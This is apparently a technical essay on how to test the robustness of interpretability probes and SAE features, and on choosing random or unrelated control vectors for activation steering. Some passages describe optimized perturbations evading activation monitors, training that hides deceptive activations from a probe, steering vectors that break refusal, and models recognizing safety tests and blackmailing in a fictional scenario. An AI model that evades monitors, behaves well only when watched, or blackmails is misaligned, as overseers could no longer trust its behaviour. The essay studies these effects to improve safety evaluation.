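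That argument works well for rounding errors, but it is weaker when the model is still being trained, because training is an optimization process. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever a probe for deceptive answers gives a high value. At the probe's layer, the gradient of the penalty points along the probe's weights w, so each update tends to push activations in the same direction as an optimized attack. The penalty can fall because the answers become honest or because the activations of deceptive answers move below the probe's threshold.

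The training signal can act on a feature even if it doesn't include the probe. In the worked example, the readout flips after the activation moves a total of 2 against w. If each training step moves the activation by 0.1 in a random direction, the effects on the readout mostly cancel, and the typical movement along w takes about 1.6 million steps to reach 2. If every step instead has a cosine of 0.1 with the attack direction, the effects add up and the readout flips after 200 steps. Each of those steps would look almost unrelated to the feature, since it is 84 degrees from the attack direction. Real training changes weights instead of moving activations freely, but the example shows that a small, consistent bias can have a large effect.

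The weight of the objection therefore depends on whether the training signal is correlated with the readout. If a developer rewards something that tends to occur when the readout is low, random noise is too mild a test. An unrestricted attack may be too severe, because it targets the readout more precisely than ordinary training does. The best evidence comes from running the training, or a smaller version of it, and checking the readout against labelled examples at several points. Random changes to the weights can serve as a comparison. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses how to study robustness by adding noise to a model's parameters instead of its inputs. Such noise is a good substitute for training only if the training updates are unrelated to the feature.

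If a feature may face a deliberate adversary, a claim that it is robust must cover optimized perturbations. Optimized inputs have already evaded detectors that read a model's activations. Random tests underestimate this threat. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced tokens in GPT-2's input and found that replacements chosen with the help of gradients disrupted the model's output and internal activations more than random replacements at the same rate. The effect on the output appeared in all six models they tested.

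Even an adversary without gradients can try repeatedly. If one rewording in a thousand flips a monitor, an attacker who tries 1,000 independent rewordings has a 63 percent chance of success. A monitor with an acceptable flip rate for ordinary users can be useless against someone who can retry. Robustness to an adversary should be judged by a worst-case test with an attack budget that matches what the adversary can do. For example, someone who can only type text cannot add an arbitrary vector to a middle layer, so a successful attack on that layer does not prove that this person could flip the monitor's readout.

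### Measures between the average and the worst case

Testers do not have to choose between the mean and the maximum. Robey and colleagues define probabilistic robustness, which tolerates a small share ρ of harmful perturbations. A readout passes if its flip rate under a stated random distribution is at most ρ. They extend the idea from flips to any measure of damage ℓ(δ), such as the change in the readout's value, by defining

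u(ρ) = the smallest u for which P(ℓ(δ) > u) ≤ ρ

In the worked example, u(0.01) is 0.80, the value given earlier for the 1 percent tail. When ρ is zero, the definition ignores only perturbations with zero total probability, and for a continuous readout it normally gives the maximum.

A tester can choose the tolerance, the highest flip rate allowed, to suit the use. If a monitor reads a million disturbed activations a day, a tolerance of 0.001 permits up to about 1,000 flips a day. Checking this tolerance by sampling is practical, since about 3,000 draws without a flip support a flip rate below 0.001 with 95 percent confidence. A tolerance of one in a billion would need about 3 billion draws.

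A bound based on the variance can reduce the number of draws, but it is often loose. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* derives such a bound for the output of any module in a network. For a single input, the change in the output stays below

C + √(V/φ)

with probability at least 1 − φ, where C bounds the size of the average shift that the perturbations cause and V bounds the variance of the change. In the worked example with pushes of length 20, C is zero and V is about 0.1, so the bound only guarantees a flip rate below about 2.4 percent, far above the true rate.

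Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, take a different route between the extremes. They summarize the damage with a norm

‖ℓ‖_q = (E[ℓ(δ)^q])^(1/q)

where E is the average over random perturbations. Setting q = 1 gives the ordinary mean. Larger values of q give more weight to the most damaging perturbations, and as q grows without limit the norm approaches the maximum. For the readout in the worked example, the norm is 0.25 at q = 1, 0.62 at q = 10, 1.9 at q = 100 and 5.7 at q = 1,000, still well below the maximum of 20.

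Ordinary sampling gives poor estimates when q is large, because it rarely finds the perturbations that dominate the average. Rice and colleagues start by drawing from the original distribution and then gradually favour perturbations with a higher loss. At each stage t, which rises from 0 to q, they draw a perturbation δ with probability proportional to ℓ(δ)^t times its original probability. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses they collect. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier at q = 1,000, this method gave 4.99, which is a better estimate than the 1.22 from ordinary sampling.

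They also compared this classifier with one trained on adversarial examples. The figures are average losses when no pixel value changes by more than 0.03, so lower is better:

| Summary rule | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (q = 1) | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| q = 10 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| q = 100 | 2.72 | 0.74 |
| q = 1,000 | 4.99 | 0.80 |
| Attack | 18.14 | 1.41 |

The ordinary classifier does better on the mean, but the ranking has already reversed at q = 10. A paper that reported only one row could favor either model, depending on the row.

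Robey and colleagues criticize these norms because q has no clear relationship to how robust a model is in practice, which makes q hard to choose. For a readout with a threshold, the tolerance ρ is usually easier to defend. The norms are more useful for comparing two features across the whole range from average to worst case.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns the result of a noise test into a guarantee against every perturbation up to a certain size, but the guarantee applies to a modified version of the readout. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. To classify a point, g adds Gaussian noise to it many times and returns the answer that f gives most often. Suppose that f has two possible answers, the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate,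 and f gives one answer with probability p, above one half. Then g keeps that answer under every perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function used earlier.

The proof shows that, among all classifiers with the same success rate p under noise, the one a given push can damage most is linear, with its boundary at right angles to the push. A push of length L lowers this classifier's success rate to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ), which stays above one half as long as L is less than R. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee requires no assumptions about f.

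Cohen and colleagues show that a linear readout f and its smoothed version g always agree, and that the certified radius R equals the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction.

For a nonlinear readout, the guarantee covers only the smoothed readout g. For example, a monitor might mark everything around an activation as harmful except for a tiny ball whose centre lies 0.1 away. In thousands of dimensions, random noise almost never moves the activation into the ball, so p is close to 1 and R is large. Yet a perturbation of length 0.1 can still change the original monitor's output. A developer who quotes the smoothed radius must therefore also deploy the smoothed readout, which requires repeated noisy readings.

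Certifying a large radius requires many draws. If all n draws give the same answer, the tester can conclude with confidence 1 − α only that p is at least α^(1/n). At 99.9 percent confidence, the tester can certify a radius of about 1.5σ with 100 matching draws, but needs around 100,000 for a radius of 4σ. With 100,000 draws, certifying a radius of 2 in the worked example requires σ to be at least about 0.5. At that σ, the noise vectors have a length of about 32, or 40 percent of the activation's length.

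The readout has to work under that much noise, because the smoothed version only returns the answer the readout gives most often under noise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of images correctly at a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67 percent. At a radius of 3, they needed more noise, and certified accuracy fell to 12 percent and ordinary accuracy to 44 percent.

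Since the theorem applies to any classifier, a tester can use it for a probe or a sparse autoencoder latent by adding noise to its input activation. Drawing 100,000 samples this way takes fairly little compute, because only the readout has to run again, but the guarantee then covers only disturbances at that layer. Adding noise at the embeddings covers disturbances that enter earlier, but each sample requires another pass through the layers in between.

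*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary, so text needs a different kind of noise. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words, replaces them with similar ones and smooths over the resulting labels to try to certify a classifier against changes to a few words. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to a language model's token embeddings, but it uses the variance in each token's probability to find uncertain reasoning steps and does not certify a radius. If a tester certifies a readout at the embeddings, the guarantee covers a replaced word only when the replacement moves the embeddings by less than the certified radius R.

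## Choosing random perturbations that make a fair baseline

Most of the random perturbations so far have been isotropic, meaning they favour no direction. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so an isotropic perturbation mostly moves an activation in ways that real texts seldom do. Other random perturbations tend to be larger in the directions where activations vary more, and a readout can pass a test with one kind and fail with the other.

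In the worked example, with 4,096 dimensions and a margin of 2, an isotropic push of length 20 typically changes the readout by only 0.31 and almost never flips it. Suppose that 1 percent of the total variance of real activations lies along w, which is about 41 times the average share for a single direction. A random push of the same length that follows the activations' variances then typically changes the readout by √0.01 × 20 = 2, and flips it about 16 percent of the time.

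### What each kind of perturbation controls for

To draw isotropic noise, a tester samples every coordinate independently from the same normal distribution and rescales the vector to the desired length. This controls only for the size of the perturbation. A candidate direction may affect the model more than isotropic noise does because activations vary a lot along that direction, whether or not it represents a feature.

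Covariance-matched noise removes that explanation. The tester collects many real activations and estimates their covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. The noise comes from a normal distribution with the same matrix. After rescaling to length L, it typically changes a linear readout with weights of length 1 by about

L · √(wᵀΣw / tr Σ)

where wᵀΣw is the variance of real activations along w and tr Σ is their total variance. For isotropic noise, this reduces to the familiar L/√d. The match covers only variances and correlations, so the noise misses any clusters in the real activations.

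The difference between two real activations from unrelated texts keeps more of that structure. Lee and Heimersheim justify this choice with the linear representation hypothesis. If an activation is a fixed bias plus a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength, then subtracting one activation from another cancels the bias and leaves a mixture of feature directions. Some features in the mixture have negative strengths, which may have no meaning in the model. The baseline is demanding because the mixture can contain the feature under test.

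Covariance-matched noise has a similar problem when used to test whether a readout survives. Suppose French texts lie on average 2 above the French probe's threshold and English texts 2 below it, and texts in the same language vary with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard deviation across both languages is then √(2² + 0.8²), or about 2.15. Unscaled noise with that covariance flips a French text with a margin of 2 about 18 percent of the time. Much of this noise is the difference between French and English, so many of the flips occur because the noise changes the feature the probe is meant to detect. If the tester estimates the covariance from French texts alone, the flip rate falls to 0.6 percent. The French-only covariance is usually fairer for testing a claim that a readout is robust.

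Rotation is a way of applying a direction, so a tester can combine it with any of these distributions. To rotate an activation a by an angle α towards a direction d, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u

where u is the part of d at right angles to a, rescaled to length 1. The activation keeps its length, whereas a straight isotropic push of length 55 would lengthen the activation in the worked example from 80 to about 97. This separates the effect of direction from the effect of length.

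However, rotation also shrinks the original activation's contribution by the factor cos α, which can flip a readout even if the random direction contributes nothing to it. Suppose the readout in the worked example has a value of 10 and a threshold of 8. Rotating the activation by 40 degrees moves it by about 55 and lowers the readout to 7.66 on average, so about two thirds of random rotations flip it. Straight isotropic pushes of the same length flip it only 1 percent of the time. Comparing a rotated baseline with a straight attack therefore means comparing two different operations.

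| Perturbation | What it controls for | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | Size | Where real activations vary |
| Covariance-matched noise | Size, variances and correlations | Clusters and other structure |
| Difference of two real activations | Size and most of the natural structure | The feature itself may be in the mixture |
| Rotation towards any of these | The activation's length | Loss of the original activation's contribution |

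### The case of the SAE errors in GPT-2

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and researchers had assumed that a small error does little harm. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested this on GPT-2 small. He replaced residual-stream activations with their SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at exactly the same distance from the original, using isotropic noise. He measured the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token probabilities P and the disturbed ones Q:

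KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t, and the result is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random points, depending on the layer.

Gurnee checked several simple explanations for why SAE reconstructions do more damage than random perturbations. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, but shrinking the original activation to the same length had almost no effect. The gap also stayed above a factor of two when he disturbed a single token instead of every token, so it did not come from errors accumulating across the text. He also compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random point, and many others did far more.

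These results seemed to show that SAEs lose information the model uses. Gurnee also suggested that the baseline might be flawed. In his example, activations lie in 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the rest have little effect on the model's output, so half of an isotropic perturbation's squared length falls in dimensions that barely matter. For small perturbations, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length. A 2.2- to 4.5-fold gap would therefore arise if only 45 to 22 percent of the dimensions affected the output and the SAE error lay entirely within them.

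A reader of the post proposed an explanation more favourable to SAEs. An error that lines up with true feature directions would concentrate its effect on a few features and do more damage than noise spread over all of them. Gurnee replied that almost every reconstruction should then be worse than random noise, and many were not.

Later in 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel improved the baseline by drawing random points with the mean and covariance of real activations. In GPT-2 small, at layer 1 and the last position of 10-token texts, pushes towards these points affected the output much more than isotropic pushes did. These points were the random baseline in the comparison described earlier, where pushes towards other real activations had an even larger effect.

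Both kinds of push subtracted part of the original activation, because they ran along the direction

d = target − original

The subtraction makes a large difference over long distances. Suppose the original and the target both have length 80 and are perpendicular. A push of length 80 along d turns the activation by 67.5 degrees, but a push of the same length perpendicular to the original turns it by only 45 degrees. Since GPT-2 rescales activations before each layer uses them, the angle is likely to matter more than the length. Candidate features such as SAE directions are not computed by subtracting the original activation, so a baseline that is computed this way is too severe for them.

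Lee and Heimersheim corrected this by building directions, which they call mixtures, from two other activations and leaving out the original. One version uses two covariance-matched random points, and the other uses two real activations. They perturbed the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 6, at every token position, over about 2 million tokens from a public collection of web pages. They increased the perturbation length from 0 to 101 and recorded the mean KL divergence of the next-token predictions. The comparison of baselines gave the same result when they repeated it with 15 million tokens.

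Directions that subtracted the original activation changed the output more than mixtures did, for both real and random points. When Lee and Heimersheim removed the subtraction, real mixtures and covariance-matched mixtures had almost the same effect, and both still changed the output much more than isotropic noise did. At this layer, the variances and correlations therefore explained nearly all the difference between isotropic noise and real variation.

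The SAE anomaly also largely disappeared. At layer 6, replacing an activation with its reconstruction caused nearly the same divergence as a covariance-matched mixture of equal length. At other layers, reconstructions sometimes caused more divergence than the baseline and sometimes less, and Lee and Heimersheim could not explain the variation. They also warn that averaging can hide the shape of individual response curves, in which the advantage of mixtures over isotropic noise was less clear.

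Even this baseline may not match an SAE error in every respect. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector, so the error depends on the activation it disturbs in a way that a mixture of two unrelated activations does not. A tester can measure part of this dependence as the angle between the error and the original activation, then correct for that part by giving the random directions the same angle.

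The choice of baseline also affects how influential SAE features appear. Every SAE that Lee and Heimersheim tested produced feature directions with more effect than isotropic noise. Compared with covariance-matched mixtures, some sets of directions had more effect and others less, depending on the type of SAE and on how many latents it used per activation, with fewer latents giving more influential directions. Lee suggests in the forum version of the paper (2024) that these directions may simply lie closer to those in which activations vary most.

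The subtraction probably doesn't explain everything in Heimersheim and Mendel's results. Subtracting the original activation doesn't affect a rotation, because a rotation discards any part of d that lies along that activation. Yet in their rotation plots, directions towards real activations change the output at smaller angles than covariance-matched directions do. The plots show individual texts at layer 1, while Lee and Heimersheim used straight pushes at layer 6, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

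### Activation plateaus

The response to a random push also depends on where the push starts. *Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) reports that when a tester moves gradually from the activation of one text to that of another, the model's later activations often hardly change for most of the way and then shift suddenly somewhere in the middle. The flat stretch is called an activation plateau. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that these flat regions appear to be much larger than the regions in which the network is exactly linear.

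Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus around real activations but not around random ones, even when the random ones had a realistic mean and covariance. The output began to change as soon as they perturbed a random activation. A robustness test that starts from synthetic activations may therefore make the model look more fragile than it is on real text.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, measured where the sudden change occurs. They pushed 1,000 real activations at layer 1 in steps of 0.5 and found the point at which the final layer's activations changed fastest. On average, this point came at a perturbation length of about 21 when the push aimed at another real activation and about 26 when it aimed at a covariance-matched random point. They computed each direction by subtracting the original activation from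 the target, so the comparison has the weakness described above.

Giglemiani and colleagues also built artificial targets from SAE latents and found that the distance to the target could affect the result. One type of target lay farther away than another and produced a later change, but the difference shrank when the team made each step a fixed fraction of that distance. A tester who pushes towards targets should match the distances to those targets as well as the length of the push.

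Plateaus make it risky to test at only one size. Meaningful and meaningless directions both appear harmless if every perturbation is small enough to stay on the plateau, and both appear disruptive if every perturbation is large enough to leave it. The difference shows up mainly at intermediate sizes, so the tester should vary the size and report the whole response curve.

Researchers disagree about why plateaus exist. Heimersheim and Mendel connect them to the error correction that superposition seems to require. A reader of their post objected that any accurate model should be insensitive to small variations in its activations, because similar texts usually need similar answers. Heimersheim answered that this explains why stability is useful, but not how the network achieves it. The difference between real and random directions had disappeared when he perturbed the last layer instead of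 an early one, which suggests that the layers in between produce the difference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also say the network may pull perturbed activations back towards the region real activations occupy, without treating individual features specially.

### Contrastive directions against a stronger baseline

A preliminary experiment from March 2026 used plateaus to compare contrastive directions with random ones in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. A contrastive, or difference-of-means, direction is the mean activation over texts with a property minus the mean over matched texts without it. The researchers built directions from English to Mandarin, from Python to Haskell and from male to female, using thirty matched prompts per class. They then rotated the activations of ten held-out prompts from one class towards the other, at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in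 Qwen, and measured how far the activations moved at the second-to-last layer.

The model responded to contrastive directions at much smaller angles than to SAE or random directions. The random directions were differences between the activations of unrelated web texts, so the result does not depend on an isotropic baseline. It also held for straight-line perturbations, for other measures of the response and for a later layer in Gemma. In most cases, the SAE directions were hard to tell apart from the random ones.

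The contrastive directions had an advantage over the random baseline. A rotation from English towards Mandarin subtracts the average English activation, and the test applied it to English prompts, so it removed something those prompts had in common. The random differences had no particular relation to the prompts. Rotation corrects for this only along each prompt's own activation, not for everything English prompts share. A closer control would subtract the mean of the starting class and add the mean of an unrelated group of texts.

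The later work by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoids much of this problem by starting from 30 short, generic web texts unrelated to the feature. Their strictest baseline is also built like a contrastive direction, by averaging 30 differences between activations, but it pairs the texts at random instead of by concept. Averaging leaves the shape of the covariance unchanged and makes the distribution closer to normal, so the result should resemble covariance-matched noise.

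They fitted the exponent described earlier, which exceeds 2 when the model responds more to single directions than to mixtures of them. These are the mean values for Gemma:

| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Randomly paired differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

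The two random baselines, isotropic and covariance-matched noise, agree here, although they disagreed sharply in GPT-2. Much of the difference between them is in how strongly the model responds to each direction. The exponent divides out that strength before comparing each pair of directions with mixtures of the same pair.

The SAE latents resembled random directions in the March experiment but differed from them in the later experiment. These results are compatible because a direction can need a large perturbation and still have more effect than mixtures that include it. The later experiment also used the 33 latents most active across 10,000 texts, whereas the March experiment mainly used latents active on the particular prompt. Whether SAE directions are "no better than random" therefore depends on the measure as well as the baseline.

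Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first set a single threshold for the response, based on isotropic random directions. They abandoned it because sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, varied across directions by a factor of up to about 70. Some directions never reached the threshold, and others crossed it almost immediately. They then set a separate threshold for each pair, which works for comparing a pair with its mixtures but not for ranking features by how much disturbance they tolerate.

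### The same noise at different scales

A baseline can have the right shape and still have the wrong size. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, proposes measuring a probe's robustness by its critical noise, the smallest amount of noise that ruins its accuracy:

σ* = the smallest σ in a fixed list at which accuracy falls below 0.6

The noise is isotropic with standard deviation σ. An accuracy of 0.6 is slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing between two classes. The original list of σ values is 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. Reblitz-Richardson applied the measure to probes that distinguish pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", using 37 checkpoints from the early training of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model. The probes reached about 95 percent accuracy by step 4,000 and stayed there, but critical noise kept changing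 and was much higher in late layers than in early ones.

Most of that pattern came from the size of the activations. Their root-mean-square (RMS) value, which is their length divided by √d, rose from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. Noise with σ = 1 is therefore as long as a typical activation in a late layer and nearly eight times as long as one in an early layer. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test after rescaling the activations at each layer and checkpoint to an RMS of 1:

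| Measurement | Raw noise | Rescaled activations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean critical noise at step 4,000 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| Mean critical noise at step 36,000 | 4.7 | 15.0 |
| Late layers relative to early layers | 7 to 15 times | About 2 times |

The apparent loss of robustness during training disappeared, and so did most of the difference between layers. Reblitz-Richardson does not treat the remaining twofold difference as real, because rescaling equalizes the size of the activations but not the shape of their covariance. Testing whether it is real would require noise matched to each layer's covariance, or activations transformed to vary equally in every direction.

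The measure also has a floor and a ceiling. A probe whose accuracy is below 0.6 before any noise is added gets the lowest value, 0.1, so the early rise in critical noise partly reflects probes becoming more accurate rather than more robust. A probe whose accuracy stays at or above 0.6 at every noise level in the list gets the highest value, 10, so two probes with very different tolerance can get the same score. When Reblitz-Richardson extended the list to 100, late layers averaged as much as 44 at one checkpoint. The means in the table use this longer list.

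For a linear probe with noise added at its own layer, the fixed list is unnecessary. Under isotropic noise, the probe's accuracy is the average of Φ(r/σ) over the test examples, where r is the flip distance, counted as negative if the probe was already wrong. A tester can solve for the critical noise, which is the σ that makes this average 0.6. Critical noise is therefore only a summary of the flip distances in this case. If every example is correct and has a flip distance of 2, it is 2/0.253, or about 7.9.

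Reblitz-Richardson used an exact calculation of this kind to compare three copies of the model, each trained further on different text. Probe accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.75 in all three. Critical noise was 2.9 for the copy trained on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and 4.1 and 4.6 for the copies trained on ordinary prose. The first copy's activations were also about 10 percent smaller. Rescaling reduced the values to 1.4, 1.75 and 1.9 and removed about two thirds of the difference. The confidence interval for the difference from one of the other copies, 0.01 to 0.91, barely excluded zero.

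Reblitz-Richardson recommends raw noise for comparisons within a layer and rescaled noise for comparisons across layers. Raw noise is safest when the model is also the same. The comparison of the three copies shows that activations at a given layer can change size during training, so comparisons between checkpoints also need rescaled noise.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting the baseline

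1. Decide which explanation the baseline has to rule out. Isotropic noise tests whether size alone explains the result. To test whether ordinary variation in the activations explains it, use covariance-matched noise or differences between real activations.

2. Collect activations from the same layer and token positions as the test, on similar texts. Use many more activations than there are dimensions, since a smaller sample leaves some directions with an estimated variance of zero. Giglemiani and colleagues used 32,000 for GPT-2's 768 dimensions. If the claim concerns a readout, estimate the covariance from texts on one side of the threshold.

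3. Start every perturbation from the same real activations, and apply the random and optimized versions in the same way, either as straight pushes or as rotations. Check whether either one subtracts part of the original activation. If the perturbation changes tokens, draw random token changes instead of adding vectors.

4. Match the final length of the perturbations, and test several sizes. Give each size as a fraction of the activation's length or of the typical distance between two real activations, and use the same convention at every layer.

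5. Run isotropic noise as well, even if it is not the main baseline. A large gap between the two results shows how much the conclusion depends on where activations normally vary.

6. Report the formula for the random directions, the number of draws and the full range of results. If the score has a floor or a ceiling, say how many readouts reached it.

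## When random or unrelated steering vectors are not neutral controls

Researchers usually steer a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations at every token position while it generates text, and then measure what it writes. They face the opposite problem to the one described so far, because a random vector sometimes changes the outcome when they expect it to do nothing.

Suppose steering a model with a vector meant to represent "this is a test" changes how often it misbehaves. The cause could be what the vector represents, or simply that the model's activations were perturbed. To tell which, researchers repeat the experiment with control vectors that are either random or built from a contrast unrelated to the behaviour. The result is easy to interpret if the controls have no effect, but in several experiments they changed safety-relevant behaviour, sometimes as much as the target vector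 did.

### Random directions and refusal

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered language models while asking them 100 harmful questions from JailbreakBench. Without steering, the models refused every question. The team drew 1,000 random isotropic directions and scaled each one to a multiple of the average activation length at the steered layer. For comparison, they also steered with 1,000 SAE directions. A second language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

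| Model | Vectors | Layer | Length of push | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1,000 random | Middle | 0.75 × activation | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 random | Middle | 0.5 × activation | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1,000 SAE | 19 | 0.75 × activation | 4.6% |

Mistakes by the judge explain little of this, since human checks confirmed 94 percent of the answers it marked as harmful. In Llama, the rates ranged from 0.1 percent for sexual content to 13 percent for fraud. The range across models is uncertain. The revised paper reports 1 to 13 percent, while the forum post *Rogue Scalpel*, by one of its co-authors, gives 2 to 27 percent.

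The models gave no harmful answers before steering, so their rate of harmful answers could only rise. Random vectors may strengthen refusal as often as they weaken it, but strengthening can't be measured on a benchmark where the model already refuses everything. An average of 4.6 percent therefore doesn't prove that random directions tend to favour harmful answers.

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added fresh Gaussian noise, instead of a fixed vector, to the activations of every layer each time the model processed its input. An automatic classifier counted the unsafe answers. Harmful output rose by up to 27 percent, and the increase was statistically significant in most of the models they tested, with 12 trials per model.

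The effect is probably real, but the design exaggerates how easily noise produces it. Shahani and Scheutz searched each model separately for noise levels that changed the score noticeably while leaving the text readable. They found no suitable level for Qwen2.5-7B, which went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output. The experiment therefore shows that damaging levels exist in most of the models, not that a typical level does damage. The noise's standard deviation is also fixed rather than scaled to the activations, so the levels are hard to compare across models.

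They also conclude that deeper safety training gives no extra protection. The support for that claim is weaker, because the experiment varied how long a small model trained on school mathematics problems, not how long it trained to refuse.

### Unrelated vectors in tests of evaluation awareness

Control vectors matter most when a developer uses steering as evidence about a model's safety. One example involves evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. According to *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no misaligned responses in its safety tests before release, but mentioned being evaluated in more than 80 percent of its written reasoning. The model may therefore have behaved well because it recognized the tests. When Anthropic steered it to suppress that recognition, misaligned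 responses sometimes became more common, although different vectors gave conflicting results.

*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report on a later experiment with a newer Claude model. With one steering vector, this model showed misaligned behaviour more often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5, while the other vectors and the random controls had "substantially smaller effects". This looks reassuring, but the quoted passage doesn't give the number of controls or the spread of their results.

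The Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model, and got a less reassuring result. The team used a fictional scenario in which the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. In *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith describes control vectors built from sentence pairs unrelated to testing or ethics. One pair differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top or bottom shelf.

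The book vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to none, and the model often wrote that it was in an evaluation. Stronger steering did not always have a larger effect. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real gaming of evaluations, but wants more evidence.

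Smith's article is an AI-generated summary that omits blackmail rates, vector lengths and the number of controls, so it doesn't show how unusual the book vector was. If the summary is accurate, the type of control may explain the difference from Anthropic's result. As in the GPT-2 experiments, a vector built from real text is likely to affect a model more than an isotropic one of equal length. GLM-5 may also be easier to disturb than the model Anthropic tested.

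Laboratories would do better to use many more controls. Smith's article advises them to rely less on unrelated vectors as a baseline, which seems backwards. Without the book vector, the team would have had no reason to doubt that the target vector worked by suppressing evaluation awareness.

### Does steering simply damage the model?

A large steering vector can disrupt everything a model does, and refusal may be one of the first behaviours to fail. The noise experiments provide some evidence for this. Shahani and Scheutz tested a reasoning model on 15 competition mathematics problems, and it solved 4 without noise. It solved between 3.2 and 4.2 on average at the three lowest noise levels, but only 0.8 to 1.8 at the three highest. They describe its reasoning as largely intact because the structure of its solutions survived, even though it solved far fewer problems at high noise.

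General damage is a weaker explanation for the steering results. At the length used in the table, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by less than 1 percent. Korznikov and colleagues also counted incoherent answers as safe, so garbled text lowers their rate of harmful answers. On one request, for example, Falcon3-7B's harmful answers peaked at 3 percent when the push was 0.75 times the activation's length, then declined as longer pushes made the text incoherent. Llama reached 18 percent on the same request, but only with pushes twice as long as its activations.

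The book vector's effect is even harder to explain by general damage to the model. If damage were the cause, steering with equal strength in either direction should produce roughly the same behavior, but one direction led to blackmail and the other led to none.

Damage could still be selective, because a multiple-choice exam requires only short answers, while refusal depends heavily on how a reply begins. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found that a vector can affect safety even when its meaning is unrelated to safety. They steered three chat models with a vector for producing JSON, a structured data format. The vector worked as intended, raising the share of valid JSON from 61 to 74 percent in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but steering of this kind also weakened refusal. They attribute this to the first few words of the reply, because a reply that opens with formatting is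 less likely to open with a refusal.

### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain it?

Researchers can estimate a refusal direction as the contrastive direction from harmless to harmful requests. A vector that points partly against this direction might weaken refusal, whatever else it represents.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models with vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy and openness, and measured how often the models answered harmful requests. For each model, they tested how well a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction predicted its effect. When the requests also contained a simple jailbreak, cosine similarity explained at least 85 percent of the variance in the vectors' effects in five models, but only 2 percent in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B.

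Vectors for sycophancy pointed against the refusal direction and made harmful answers more common, as one might expect. But a vector for coordinating with other AI systems pointed towards refusal and made harmful answers rarer, so a vector's alignment with the refusal direction predicted its effect better than the name of the behaviour did. The reported p-values imply only about nine vectors per model, which is few for such a strong claim, but the pattern recurred in five models. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction also reduced its effect on safety.

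In *Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov and colleagues reject overlap with the refusal direction as the explanation for their results. The SAE directions that broke refusal had a cosine near zero with the refusal direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a less than 0.1 percent chance of falling close to the refusal direction, yet 387 of the 1,000 random directions broke refusal on at least five requests.

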